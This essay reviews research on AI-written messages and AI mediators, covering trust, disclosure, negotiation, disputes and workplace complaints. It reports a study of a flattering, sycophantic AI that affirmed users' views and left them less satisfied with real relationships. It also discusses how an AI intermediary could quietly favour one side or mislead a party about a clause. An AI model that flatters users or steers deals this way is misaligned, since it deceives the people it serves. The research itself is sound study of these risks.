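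Ruth has a different reason. She may want the gas company to think about the gas instead of her tenses, and a speaker might want an accent filter for the same reason. Kadoma and colleagues' results suggest this could backfire, because fluent English can itself arouse suspicion. But all the press releases in their study were fluent, so the results can't show whether a second-language writer loses more by sounding foreign or by sounding like AI.

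Malik and Awan suggest giving writers a "fingerprint budget", a setting for how much of their style a rewrite should keep. That would suit Ruth, who might want to keep very little of her style in a letter to the gas company and all of it in a letter to her sister.

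## How AI help changes trust between correspondents

A tenant who thinks her landlord wrote his apology himself may decide that he is decent after all and be more patient when something else breaks. If she learns that he typed five words into an assistant and never read the result, she may trust him less than before, even though the message is the same.

Trusting a correspondent means being willing to rely on what that person writes. This trust rests on judgments of the person's competence (whether they know what they are talking about and can do what they promise), goodwill (whether they care how things turn out for you) and sincerity (whether they mean what they write). The tenant could believe that her landlord sincerely wants to fix the boiler and still doubt that he can find a good plumber.

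AI can change these judgments through the words it supplies and through the reader's belief that it supplied them. Either effect can occur without the other, because readers can miss AI help or suspect it where there was none.

| | She thinks the landlord wrote it | She thinks AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord wrote it | Ordinary apology | False suspicion |
| AI wrote it | Unnoticed help | Known help |

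Moving down a column changes the words, while moving across a row changes only what the tenant believes.

### Suggested replies between strangers

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2021, journal version 2023), Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues gave an early demonstration that words and beliefs can affect trust in opposite directions. They tested Google's smart replies, which were short suggested phrases from a much simpler system than today's language models.

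In the first experiment, 438 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, chatted by text in pairs to agree on three ways the site could better handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to have suggested replies shown to both partners, only one, or neither. Afterwards, each person rated how cooperatively their partner had communicated and how friendly and warm the partner seemed, which the researchers call affiliation. They also guessed how often their partner had used suggestions.

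Random access matters because people who tap "Sounds good!" may be more easy-going than those who don't, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would confuse personality with the effect of the tool. When chance decides who has access, the two groups have similar personalities on average, and access is the only systematic difference between them. In its simplest form, the effect of a partner's use is then

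(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / (*U*₁ − *U*₀),

where *R*₁ and *R*₀ are the average ratings of partners with and without access, and *U*₁ and *U*₀ are the shares of their messages that were suggestions. With invented numbers, if access raised ratings by 0.2 points and the share from 0 to 0.2, the estimated effect of moving from no suggestions to nothing but suggestions would be one point. Statisticians call this instrumental-variable estimation. Hohenstein and colleagues used a version that estimated the effects of both partners' use together.

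Suggestions made up 14.3% of messages on average. When a partner used more of them, participants rated that partner as more cooperative and felt more affiliation. Both effects were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.027 and 0.012). But the more participants thought their partner had used suggestions, the lower they rated the partner on both measures, even after the analysis accounted for actual use.

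Participants were also poor at guessing whether their partner had used AI. The correlation between actual and suspected use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion. A partner could benefit from the AI's friendly wording without being suspected, and someone who had typed their own words could still be harmed by suspicion.

The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm, because the researchers randomly assigned who had access to AI help, but not who suspected their partner of using it. Someone who disliked a curt partner may have decided afterwards that the curtness came from a machine.

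The estimated benefit also depends on the assumption that access to suggested replies affects ratings only through the suggestions people send. But someone who sees three cheerful options may type a more cheerful message of her own, as Hancock and colleagues had argued. In that case, AI still caused the warmer tone, but the calculation overstates the effect of the tapped replies.

In the second experiment, 299 pairs discussed a policy issue under one of four conditions: with Google's suggestions, with only positive suggestions ("I can't agree more"), with only negative ones ("No you are not"), or with none. Software scored the emotional tone of each conversation from −1 to 1. Conversations with Google's suggestions were about as positive as those with only positive ones, and both were about a third of a standard deviation more positive than conversations with negative suggestions or none.

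This makes it plausible that friendlier wording caused the better ratings in the first experiment, though partners in the second didn't rate each other. All the participants were strangers with no reason to expect another conversation. The tenant has years of experience with her landlord, and one warm message may not outweigh it.

### When readers suspect current models

More recent experiments have mostly shown people single messages written by language models, so they reveal more about readers' beliefs than about how AI changes a live conversation.

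*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), a University of Michigan study, tested whether people suspect AI in everyday messages. The scenarios included personal and professional messages, from strangers and from people the reader knew well. In an article for the news site The Conversation, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 Americans in four groups. All the messages came from AI, but the researchers told one group that a person had written them, told another that AI had, reminded a third that AI might have been involved, and told the fourth nothing.

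People who knew about the AI described the sender in fewer positive and more negative words, according to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*. People told nothing about AI rated the sender as highly as those who believed a person had written the message. Even with a reminder about AI, people's impressions were much closer to those of the "human" group than to those of the "AI" group.

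Unfamiliarity with the tools doesn't explain this lack of suspicion. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, notes that 46% of the 647 participants in one of the experiments had used AI to write a message in the previous two weeks. But the senders were fictional, so readers had no earlier messages from them for comparison. A tenant used to one-line replies from her landlord might well wonder whether the landlord really wrote "truly sorry about the cold nights".

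Readers also seem to doubt kind messages more than hostile ones. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, December 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. The closest match is a study published in *PNAS* ten days earlier, since Zhu and Molnar's paper has a different main finding. According to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), the *PNAS* study asked 1,122 people to tell real social media posts about a 2024 US presidential debate from AI-generated ones. They were right in 58.6% of comparisons, and tended to attribute negative posts to people and positive posts to AI. However, Europa Press' *Los usuarios apenas distinguen las publicaciones políticas creadas por IA* (2026) credits that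 study to Georgetown University, so its link to the Michigan report is uncertain.

Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told SMC España that some of the supposedly human posts may also have come from AI. If so, some of the participants' correct answers were counted as mistakes.

People have some reason to suspect that a cheerful message was written with AI, since Google's suggestions were so positive. But a language model will also write an angry message if asked. If the tenant uses a tool to sharpen her complaint, the landlord may take all the added anger as hers, because anger is what he least expects from a machine.

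### What readers learn from a label

Khadpe and colleagues found that an AI label lowered readers' opinion of a friend who apologised but not of a friend who blamed them. Their explanation is that a labelled message is weaker evidence of the sender's character. They tested this directly by asking 119 people how likely a warm person, and a cold person, would be to write such a message, on a scale from 1 to 9. From the answers they calculated

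*V* = *w* / (*w* + *c*),

where *w* is the rating for a warm person and *c* the rating for a cold one. A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't help to tell them apart. If the ratings were true probabilities and the reader began with no idea which kind of person the sender was, *V* would be the probability that the sender is warm.

The apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with one. The blaming message scored 0.39 without a label and 0.50 with one, but that change was not statistically significant. ChatGPT wrote all the messages, including the unlabelled ones, so the difference came entirely from what readers believed about who wrote them.

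In the larger experiment, with 280 people, an AI label also lowered the friend's warmth score for a thank-you message, from 5.59 to 4.76 out of 7. The score for a boast went from 4.08 to 4.31, which was not a significant change. This supports the idea that a label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, since a general dislike of AI users should have lowered all the scores. But a labelled apology still earned a higher warmth score than a labelled accusation, so readers still learned something from the message.

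The explanation works less well for competence. Khadpe and colleagues found that, across all four kinds of message, the label reduced the friend's competence score from 4.70 to 4.09. Readers took the need for help as a sign of weaker skill, so the label on the landlord's message could make the tenant doubt the landlord's ability as well as his remorse.

### Learning about AI after reading

The tenant might learn about the AI only after she has formed an opinion of the apology. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that followed this order with 261 readers in Japan. Each read four texts from a set of 18, which included a thank-you letter, a diary entry and an encyclopedia article, and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told readers that some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100,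 came from AI, highlighted the sentences they attributed to it and asked for the ratings again. AI had actually written all the texts, and a person had lightly corrected them.

The analysis covered 990 pairs of ratings. The larger the AI's announced share, the more readers lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less they wanted future contact. Ratings fell most for personal letters, which lost about 0.3 points more than descriptive texts on a seven-point scale for trustworthiness, and about 0.5 more for both caring and likability.

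Perceived competence followed a different pattern. The model's estimated loss was about 0.6 points for writers of descriptive texts and about 0.3 points for writers of personal letters. Nakano and colleagues describe this difference as AI boosting perceived competence, although the letter writers still lost some. The difference makes sense if people expect expertise from someone who writes an encyclopedia article and affection from someone who writes to a friend in hospital.

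The readers' comments suggest that even a little AI help can damage an apology. One person who was told that AI had supplied 10% of an apology letter wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere." Another 132 comments called the writing mechanical or unnatural. These readers had seen the same words before they were told about the AI help, so learning about it may have changed how the style seemed to them, though some may have had doubts from the start.

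Asking the same questions twice may have exaggerated the losses. A participant who rates an author, learns about the AI and then sees the questionnaire again can guess that the researchers expect a change. Khadpe and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person only one version, and also found losses.

Two experiments from October 2026 also showed different people different versions of a message. Lee reports that researchers at Shenzhen University and Cardiff Business School gave 546 people a student's apology to an instructor and 561 people a thank-you letter to a teacher. Each version had a clear sign of AI use, an ambiguous one or none. Clearer signs made the messages seem less sincere. Excluding variation due to other factors in the experiment, the signs accounted for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for the apology and 9% for the thank-you letter. Most participants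 were Chinese students aged 18 to 24, so the penalty isn't confined to older people or to Western countries.

Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't always change how people respond to it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested messages about policy issues on 1,601 Americans and found the labelled ones as persuasive as the unlabelled ones. Readers can judge an argument without knowing much about its author, but an apology means little unless it reveals something about the person making it. Ruth's letter about the gas smell is closer to the policy messages, since the gas company could act on it without any opinion of her character.

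Some labels have little effect because people overlook them. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which an AI label on nutrition advice made no meaningful difference to ratings. But only about 42% of those who saw the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source, so the result can't show that readers would accept AI help if they noticed it.

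### The disclosure dilemma

Disclosure means telling the recipient that AI helped to produce a message. Suppose the landlord reads the assistant's draft, agrees with it and wonders whether to tell the tenant. He faces an argument with three steps:

1. If he tells her, she will trust him less.
2. If he says nothing, she will take the words as his own and think better of him than she would if she knew.
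3. He has to do one or the other, so he must either lose trust or keep trust that rests on a false belief.

Recipients add to the pressure on senders both to disclose AI use and to hide it. Setionago (2026) reports in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that people generally prefer others to disclose their use of AI, but in the experiments they rated senders who did so lower.

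A selfish landlord would also consider the risk that she finds out some other way. Let *d* be the trust he loses by telling her, *e* the trust he loses if someone else exposes him, and *p* the chance of exposure. Silence is then cheaper for him, on average, whenever

*p* × *e* < *d*.

Being exposed for using AI does seem to damage trust more than admitting it. Lee cites 13 University of Arizona experiments, with more than 5,000 people in total, in which trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use. But if exposure does twice as much damage as admission, senders still lose less trust on average by staying silent, unless they expect to be caught more than half the time. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that the chance is much lower for a single message. University of Michigan News (2026) concludes that people who use AI as a shortcut will most likely get away with it.

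The risk is higher between people who write to each other for years. AI help with one apology may pass unnoticed, but the landlord would have to keep up the style, and he might forward a message with his instruction to the assistant still in it. The tenant would then have reason to doubt every kind message from the landlord, including the ones he wrote himself.

His silence can also affect other people if it comes to light and makes readers more suspicious in general. In the Shenzhen and Cardiff experiments, some participants first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation. They were more suspicious of a later message and rated it as less sincere, even though it showed no sign of AI. In the thank-you experiment, this suspicion also made them less willing to return the gratitude. A sincere person who writes well could therefore be distrusted because other people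 used AI.

The second step of the argument is weaker for small changes. Ruth meant every word of her letter to the gas company, and a grammar tool corrected her verbs. By not mentioning the tool, she gives the company a slightly false idea of her English, but her English is irrelevant to her gas service. If she were applying for a job as a translator, not mentioning it would mislead the employer about something important. Whether silence deceives depends on what the recipient is likely to infer from the wording and do as a result, so the amount of AI text is a poor guide by itself.

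### Possible ways out

Nakano and colleagues propose that writing software should explain why the sender used AI, rather than only giving a percentage. If the disclosure read "I used AI to correct my English," the gas company would know that the complaint was Ruth's own. Comments from readers in their experiment give this idea some support. The most common theme, with 183 comments, was that AI had played an appropriate supporting role, and about two-thirds of those comments concerned texts with an announced AI share below half. But the experiment varied only the percentage, so it can't show how much trust an explanation would preserve.

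For an apology, a specific disclosure may do more harm than a vague one. "I asked AI to say sorry for me" is honest but would probably destroy the tenant's remaining goodwill. Nakano and colleagues also suggest adapting the help to the emotional setting and making the writer's effort visible. An assistant could respond to "say sorry about the heating" by asking the landlord what he regrets and what he intends to do about it. If he answers in his own words, the tenant can learn something about him from the final message, even if the tool improves the grammar. He could also describe the tool's role without embarrassment, which is a reasonable test of whether he should be using it.

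Senders might instead look for signs that are hard to fake. Hindi (2026), in *Does a typo prove you're human?*, discusses how the meaning of spelling mistakes is changing. Nicole Ellison, who studies communication technology at the University of Michigan, earlier found that people thought less of writers who made typos, for example in online dating. Now a typo can suggest that a person wrote the message. But software can add typos as easily as it removes them, so this sign will lose its value once enough people rely on it.

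Actions are better evidence of competence and goodwill. If the landlord turns up with a plumber on the day he promised, the tenant learns something about him regardless of who wrote the apology. None of these experiments measured that kind of trust over time. Participants rated other people, mostly strangers or fictional characters, minutes after a message or a short conversation.

Disclosure solves the tenant's side of the dilemma only if she notices it. A small label in the footer would let the landlord say he had disclosed the help. But if she overlooked it, as most readers of the nutrition text apparently did, he would keep her trust while she still wrongly believed he had written without help.

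### Whether the penalty will fade

Familiarity with AI seems to make people a little more forgiving. In the Japanese study, readers who considered themselves more skilled with AI generally reacted less harshly as the announced share of AI help rose, although different skills mattered for different ratings. Molnar reports a smaller effect in the Katie Couric Media version of his article. When a sender disclosed using AI, people who used it at least every other day judged the sender only slightly less harshly than people who rarely or never used it. When nobody mentioned AI, frequent users were no more suspicious than others.

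These comparisons are between different people at one point in time, so they can't show that someone who takes up AI becomes more tolerant. People who already liked the technology may simply use it more. Still, if heavy use removed the penalty, the heavy users in Molnar's experiments should not have imposed one.

Setionago reports that people greatly overestimate how much others rely on AI compared with themselves. This can be consistent with the Michigan finding that people rarely suspect AI use in a particular message, because a person can believe that everyone else uses AI and still not think of it while reading an email from a friend.

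The penalty is the gap in trust between senders who disclose AI help and senders who say nothing, so it can shrink in two ways. Readers may come to accept AI help as they accept spellcheckers, which would raise trust in those who disclose. Or they may begin to suspect every polished message, which would lower trust in those who say nothing. In Khadpe and colleagues' terms, the unlabelled apology would fall from 0.75 towards the labelled apology's 0.50. The landlord would then lose no trust by disclosing, because the tenant would no longer learn much from any well-written apology.

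For now, most readers assume that an unlabelled message was written without AI. Molnar expects this could change as awareness of AI grows, according to University of Michigan News. The effect of the 90-second video suggests that it wouldn't take much to change this assumption.

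## What happens to relationships, disputes and agreements

Suppose the tenant accepts the apology, and she and the landlord agree that he will replace the boiler's pump by Friday and she will pay £200 less next month. If an AI system helped them reach this deal, it could affect how close they feel to each other, how satisfied they are, whether they keep the agreement, and whether they are willing to speak again.

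A ten-minute experiment can record an early sign of each outcome.

| Outcome | What ten minutes can show | What takes months |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Whether each feels understood | Whether they turn to each other in trouble |
| Satisfaction | How they rate the conversation or deal | Whether the rating survives the first problem |
| Agreements kept | Whether they sign | Whether he fixes the boiler and she pays |
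| Willingness to speak again | Whether they choose another round | Whether they are on speaking terms next year |

How people feel right after a conversation is a useful early sign, since someone who leaves feeling insulted is less likely to come back. But it can also mislead. If an agreement says only that the landlord will "sort out the heating promptly", the landlord and tenant may both be pleased at first because each has a different date in mind, and then quarrel a few days later.

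### Help for political opponents

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early experiment in which 1,574 Americans chatted online about gun laws in October 2022, each with someone who disagreed. In some randomly chosen pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It offered three rewordings of a message: one restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their view as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. Writers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they accepted about two-thirds of them.

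Most of the benefit went to the assistant user's conversation partner. Partners of people who got at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in chats without AI. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect and listen to opponents in general, a difference that rose to about 6 points in the longest chats. The people who used the assistant didn't find the conversation better, though their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount. The assistant didn't change people's opinions on guns more than an ordinary chat did.

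The rewordings covered the same topics as the originals but contained more hedges, so some writers may have sounded less committed than they were. Comparing topics alone would not reveal this difference.

Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no evidence that the effects had lasted. One short chat with a stranger probably couldn't have had a lasting effect, whether a person or an AI worded the messages.

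Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, moved from pairs to small groups. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the group sees. Members rank those drafts and criticise the winner, and the system then writes a revised version. The whole procedure took about 15 minutes per question, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

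The 5,734 participants in the research preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* notes that reading one another's opinions alone did not have that effect. The mediation itself therefore probably mattered.

In this case, members agreed by approving a paragraph that nobody had to act on, and they could complete the procedure without ever speaking to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should instead support the human and relational side of deliberation. That side matters for the tenant and landlord because they will have to deal with each other again the next time something breaks.

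### Choosing whom to talk to next

Most of these results are ratings, but the study of network segregation recorded what people did. In 80 online sessions, participants discussed a controversial topic in small groups for four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay, join another group or start a new one. Some sessions had no AI. In others, GPT-4o suggested messages that either argued for the participant's own view or also took account of what others in the group thought.

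People with different opinions mixed more when the suggestions took account of others' views. The correlation between the opinions of people in the same group fell by 0.135, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the suggestions pressed the participant's own view, that correlation didn't change reliably, but the groups moved further apart than they did without AI. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their opinion, so the mixing was almost entirely due to whom they chose to talk to.

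The researchers had told the self-centred version to reinforce a participant's stance "even if it is divisive", so it was probably harsher than an ordinary writing tool. In a separate experiment the following year, participants saw only a written reminder to acknowledge others' points and look for common ground. The reminder had no detectable effect on who talked to whom. People may know they should be gracious but still need help finding the words during an argument.

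Staying in a group is better evidence than a rating that people are willing to speak again, but staying committed them to only three more minutes with strangers.

### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

Negotiators often miss deals that would suit them both better because each hides information. A buyer who urgently needs something won't mention her deadline before the price is agreed, since the seller could hold out for more. In 1985, the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed that the two sides first make a deal as usual. A neutral outsider would then talk to each in private and suggest a revised deal, which would replace the first only if both accepted it. With a price already agreed, the buyer can admit that she is in a hurry, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

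Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this at Stanford with an AI as the outsider. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. One person played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a buyer who owned a small business. In one of two randomly assigned groups, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side confidentially about its interests and drafted a new proposal.

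Both sides accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms about when the buyer would pay and how the seller would transfer the domain. Only 16% of the pairs had included anything besides the price in their own deals. Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the group without the AI. People with the AI also rated their agreements 0.71 points fairer, but no clearer or easier to carry out.

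Earlier software for the same purpose did much worse. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of one system in which only 21 of the 163 pairs that could have improved their deal did so. That system relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and it made them reopen the bargaining themselves. GPT-4.1 asked people about their interests after they had negotiated and wrote the new terms, so they only had to say yes or no.

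The satisfaction figure probably overstates what the new terms were worth. The comparison group had no interview after the deal, so, as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge, some of the difference may come from the extra attention or from being offered something described as good for both sides. Participants were also told they could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good final agreement, "including price and other terms", which gave them a reason to welcome extra terms. And because the domain was imaginary, they never had to carry out the terms, such as transferring it on time.

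### What the right to refuse protects

Call the original deal *d* and the proposal *p*, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ measure how good a deal is for each side. If both people judge their own interests correctly, they will adopt *p* only when

*u*₁(*p*) ≥ *u*₁(*d*) and *u*₂(*p*) ≥ *u*₂(*d*).

Suppose a tenant and her landlord have a deal that gives her a pump by Friday and £200. An AI then interviews them both and proposes that he give a day's notice of the plumber's visit and that she stay home to open the door. If she can't miss work, she can refuse and keep the first deal. She will therefore be no worse off, even if the AI is biased or wrong about what she wants.

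But the rule doesn't govern how they share the gain. Suppose the first deal is worth 50 points to each of them. A proposal worth 51 to her and 69 to him would pass, and so would one worth 60 to each. If the AI shows them only the lopsided proposal, she has no reason to refuse it, because she doesn't know about the equal one. An intermediary could therefore favour the landlord in every deal it improves without making any tenant worse off.

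The right to refuse protects the tenant only from terms she understands. If the AI both drafts a clause and explains it to her, a misleading explanation could lead her to accept something that harms her. And if she agreed to the first deal because she was cold and desperate, the rule guarantees only that the second deal will be no worse than the first.

A tenant can reveal something to her landlord through the AI even if she refuses its proposal. If she confides that she can't afford to move and the AI proposes a longer lease, the landlord may guess why, even if the AI never repeats her words. He can use that guess at the next rent review, whereas the seller of a web domain, who may never meet the buyer again, has little use for the buyer's secret once they have fixed the price. Raiffa's reason for speaking freely after a deal is therefore weaker in lasting relationships.

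The tenant and landlord can make an agreement that suits them both but harms their neighbours, who have no say in it. For example, they might agree to run the boiler at night, and the noise might keep Omar awake.

### An AI mediator in an angry dispute

A dispute is harder to settle than a sale because at least one side feels wronged. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a customer. The customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived and wanted a refund. The seller believed the customer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o played the customer in every dispute, and sellers learned this only afterwards.

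Some disputes had no mediator, some had a person recruited online with no special training, and some had an AI. In the AI version, a small model determined when to intervene and GPT-5 wrote the message.

Sellers' negative emotion fell from an average of 0.24 just before the AI's messages to 0.18 just after, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mediators tend to step in when tempers are high, so some of that emotion might have faded anyway. To check, the researchers had the AI mark the points in unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly after those points, or after human mediators' messages. However, the emotion scores came from another language model, whose anger scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.58).

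Calmer sellers were not clearly more likely to settle. Someone walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. With so few disputes, those differences could easily be due to chance.

The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. To measure whether settlements improved, Hale and Gratch had each side divide 100 points among the issues and added up what each side won. The customer gave 57 points to a refund, 16 to removing the seller's review, 14 to keeping their own review and 13 to an apology. The average seller gave about 39 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to removing the customer's review, 16 to keeping their own and 15 to an apology. If the seller pays a full refund and both remove their reviews, the customer gets 73 points and the seller 30, for a total of 103. If they sign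 a formal agreement in which neither side concedes anything, the total is 69.

The AI's advantage over human mediators grew as the two sides' priorities differed more, which is when trades can help most. This pattern was statistically significant for sellers' own points (*p* = 0.04) but not quite significant for the combined total (*p* = 0.056), which included the points of a customer played by a computer program. A professional mediator might have done better than the untrained ones.

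Knowing when to step in may be a separate difficulty for AI mediators. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six older models simulated arguments between people from different cultures and asked where a mediator should speak. The models chose the right turn 11% to 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

### Advice before the conversation

Many people use AI to decide what to say and then write the message themselves. This falls just outside the 2020 definition of AI-mediated communication because the AI doesn't write or edit the message, but it may matter more to a close relationship than a button that adjusts a message's tone.

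For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for this kind of advice. About half saw little or no effect on their relationships. The rest thought it had helped, and one man said he had a girlfriend partly because of the AI. Those who had benefited tended to use it less over time, often because they felt they had learned to manage without it.

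Most interviewees would take a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort. One nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. This contrasts with the experiments in which an AI label made an apology seem less warm, perhaps because asking for advice takes thought while accepting a finished text doesn't. But the interviewees all used AI themselves, and Wan and Hwang didn't interview the partners, parents and friends on the other side.

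A few interviewees worried that the AI's tendency to avoid conflict hid deeper problems. One case in the study shows why this is hard to judge. A blind man's parents refused to let him attend his grandfather's funeral, and he thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared the grief and the crowd would be too much for him. He felt closer to them afterwards. The explanation may well have been right, but the AI had only his account, and a kinder view of his parents' motives doesn't settle whether they should have kept him away.

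An AI that takes the user's side carries a different risk. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Participants who used AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. For some, the AI was flattering and affirmed their views; for others, it was neutral or challenging.

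In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people who used a neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others and felt equally understood by them. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the flattering group that gap was only 0.13 points. The researchers conclude that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends and family.

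The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. They also chose topics where the user might be in the wrong, such as refusing to help someone, so flattery could do more harm than it would in everyday use. Nobody knows whether the effect grows, levels off or disappears after three weeks. Companies still have a reason to offer flattering AI, because in another of the experiments 54.6% of 500 people chose it over the neutral and challenging versions.

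### Do polished complaints still work?

Suppose the letting agent wants to tell her boss that the firm keeps sending unqualified plumbers, and she asks a chatbot to make the complaint sound professional. The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) suggests that the rewrite could weaken her complaint. The headline refers to one study, but the article combines six, and by its description none of them compared polished complaints with plain ones.

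In research by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, 1,100 participants doubted a writer's sincerity when the writer had used AI for more than light help. SciTechDaily's *How AI's Perfect Emails Can Backfire With Your Team* appears to cover the same research. It reports that employees accepted light AI editing of their managers' messages but found the managers insincere, lazy or less competent when AI had shaped the tone or the whole message.

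That doesn't show how a manager would react to an employee's complaint. A manager can check the plumbers' qualifications no matter who worded the email, but one who would rather not might welcome the AI wording as an excuse to dismiss the complaint.

The word "silence" in the headline fits a different source in the article, a survey of 203 service workers. Workers who were more aware of AI made fewer suggestions and gave fewer safety warnings, apparently because they felt insecure in their jobs. In a survey of 319 hotel employees, the opposite was true of those with supportive managers. As reported, neither result is about using AI to write a complaint.

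Nearly three-quarters of European business leaders report an increase in AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims (Colletta, 2026, *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise*). The law firm Husch Blackwell remarks in *ChatGPT, Esquire*, an article for employers, that these complaints are starting to sound alike. If managers come to treat that style as a sign of a weak case, people with strong cases will suffer too. In *Understanding Risks Of Employees' AI-Drafted Complaints*, the lawyer Rebecca Foxwell urges investigators to adapt so that the process stays fair and grounded in fact.

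Employees often soften their complaints before any tool does. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) describes a consulting firm where staff filled in a survey and then talked to an AI interviewer about the same themes. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, someone rated a theme favourably in the survey and then raised a serious concern in the interview. Even in the interviews, people toned down what they said and limited how far they went. If the letting agent has already reduced "unqualified" to "perhaps not ideal", a tool that softens her email again may leave nothing for her boss to act on.

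*'It's just his AI and my AI going back and forth'* (Munis, 2026) describes an employee who suspected that AI had written her boss's message and asked her own AI what it meant. Her boss may also use AI to read what she writes.

A simple, direct test would be to give real workplace investigators the same complaint in plain and polished versions and see which one they follow up.

### When one side has a real grievance

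The strangers who argued about guns owed each other only a fair hearing, so feeling understood was a reasonable measure of success. That measure is less suitable for the landlord and tenant, because the landlord owes the tenant a working boiler. If an AI helps them have a pleasant conversation but the flat stays cold, both may report a better relationship even though only the landlord has gained.

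Her anger may also be useful to her. Hale and Gratch cite research in which anger won concessions in ordinary deal-making. In disputes, however, it tends to provoke anger in return and make people less willing to compromise. A calmer message could therefore get the boiler repaired sooner, and a tenant who mainly wants the heat back might welcome the help. Still, in a survey that Hale and Gratch cite, most professional mediators said they encourage people to express their emotions freely.

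Smoother wording helps the tenant only if it keeps her deadline and her warning about the rent. If it drops either one, the landlord has a more comfortable conversation and the tenant is worse off.

Trade-offs raise a similar problem. In the jersey dispute, one of the AI's proposals gave the customer a full refund but made them pay to return the jersey. That is a sensible compromise if the customer misread the listing, but if the seller sent the wrong jersey, the customer would be paying for the seller's mistake. The scoring system scores both cases the same because it measures how much each side wanted something, not who was right. A mediator that doesn't know the facts may have no better option than to suggest a compromise, but it should then leave room for someone to establish them.

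### The outcomes nobody has measured

Nobody has yet measured whether people keep the agreements an AI intermediary helped them reach, or whether the same quarrel returns a few months later. Nobody has followed couples, relatives or colleagues through a year of AI-assisted messages and asked both sides whether they had grown closer. Researchers also don't know whether people who rely on such help get better or worse at handling conflict without it. Some of Wan and Hwang's interviewees felt they had improved, but nobody tested whether they had.

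The tenant's property-management platform could answer some of these questions by offering a tone assistant to a random half of its tenants and recording, over a year, how long repairs took, how often rent arrived late, how many tenants renewed their leases and how many made formal complaints. Complaint counts alone would not be enough, because complaints fall both when landlords fix things and when tenants give up asking. Repair times would help distinguish the two.

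## When many messages are pushed in the same direction

When a tone assistant makes one tenant sound more patient, it affects one repair. If the same assistant edits thousands of posts about a public question, the changes can together alter the debate, even if each is too small for the writer to notice. Suppose the tenant's city is considering a rent cap, and she writes on a neighbourhood platform, "A rent cap might help people in buildings like ours." She presses "improve" and gets, "A rent cap would protect families like ours." She supports the cap anyway, so she posts it.

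Each version of a post gets a score from 0 (against the cap) to 1 (in favour). Directional bias, as before, is the average of the rewrite's score minus the original's. If her original scores 0.65 and the rewrite 0.73, her post has shifted by 0.08 in favour of the cap.

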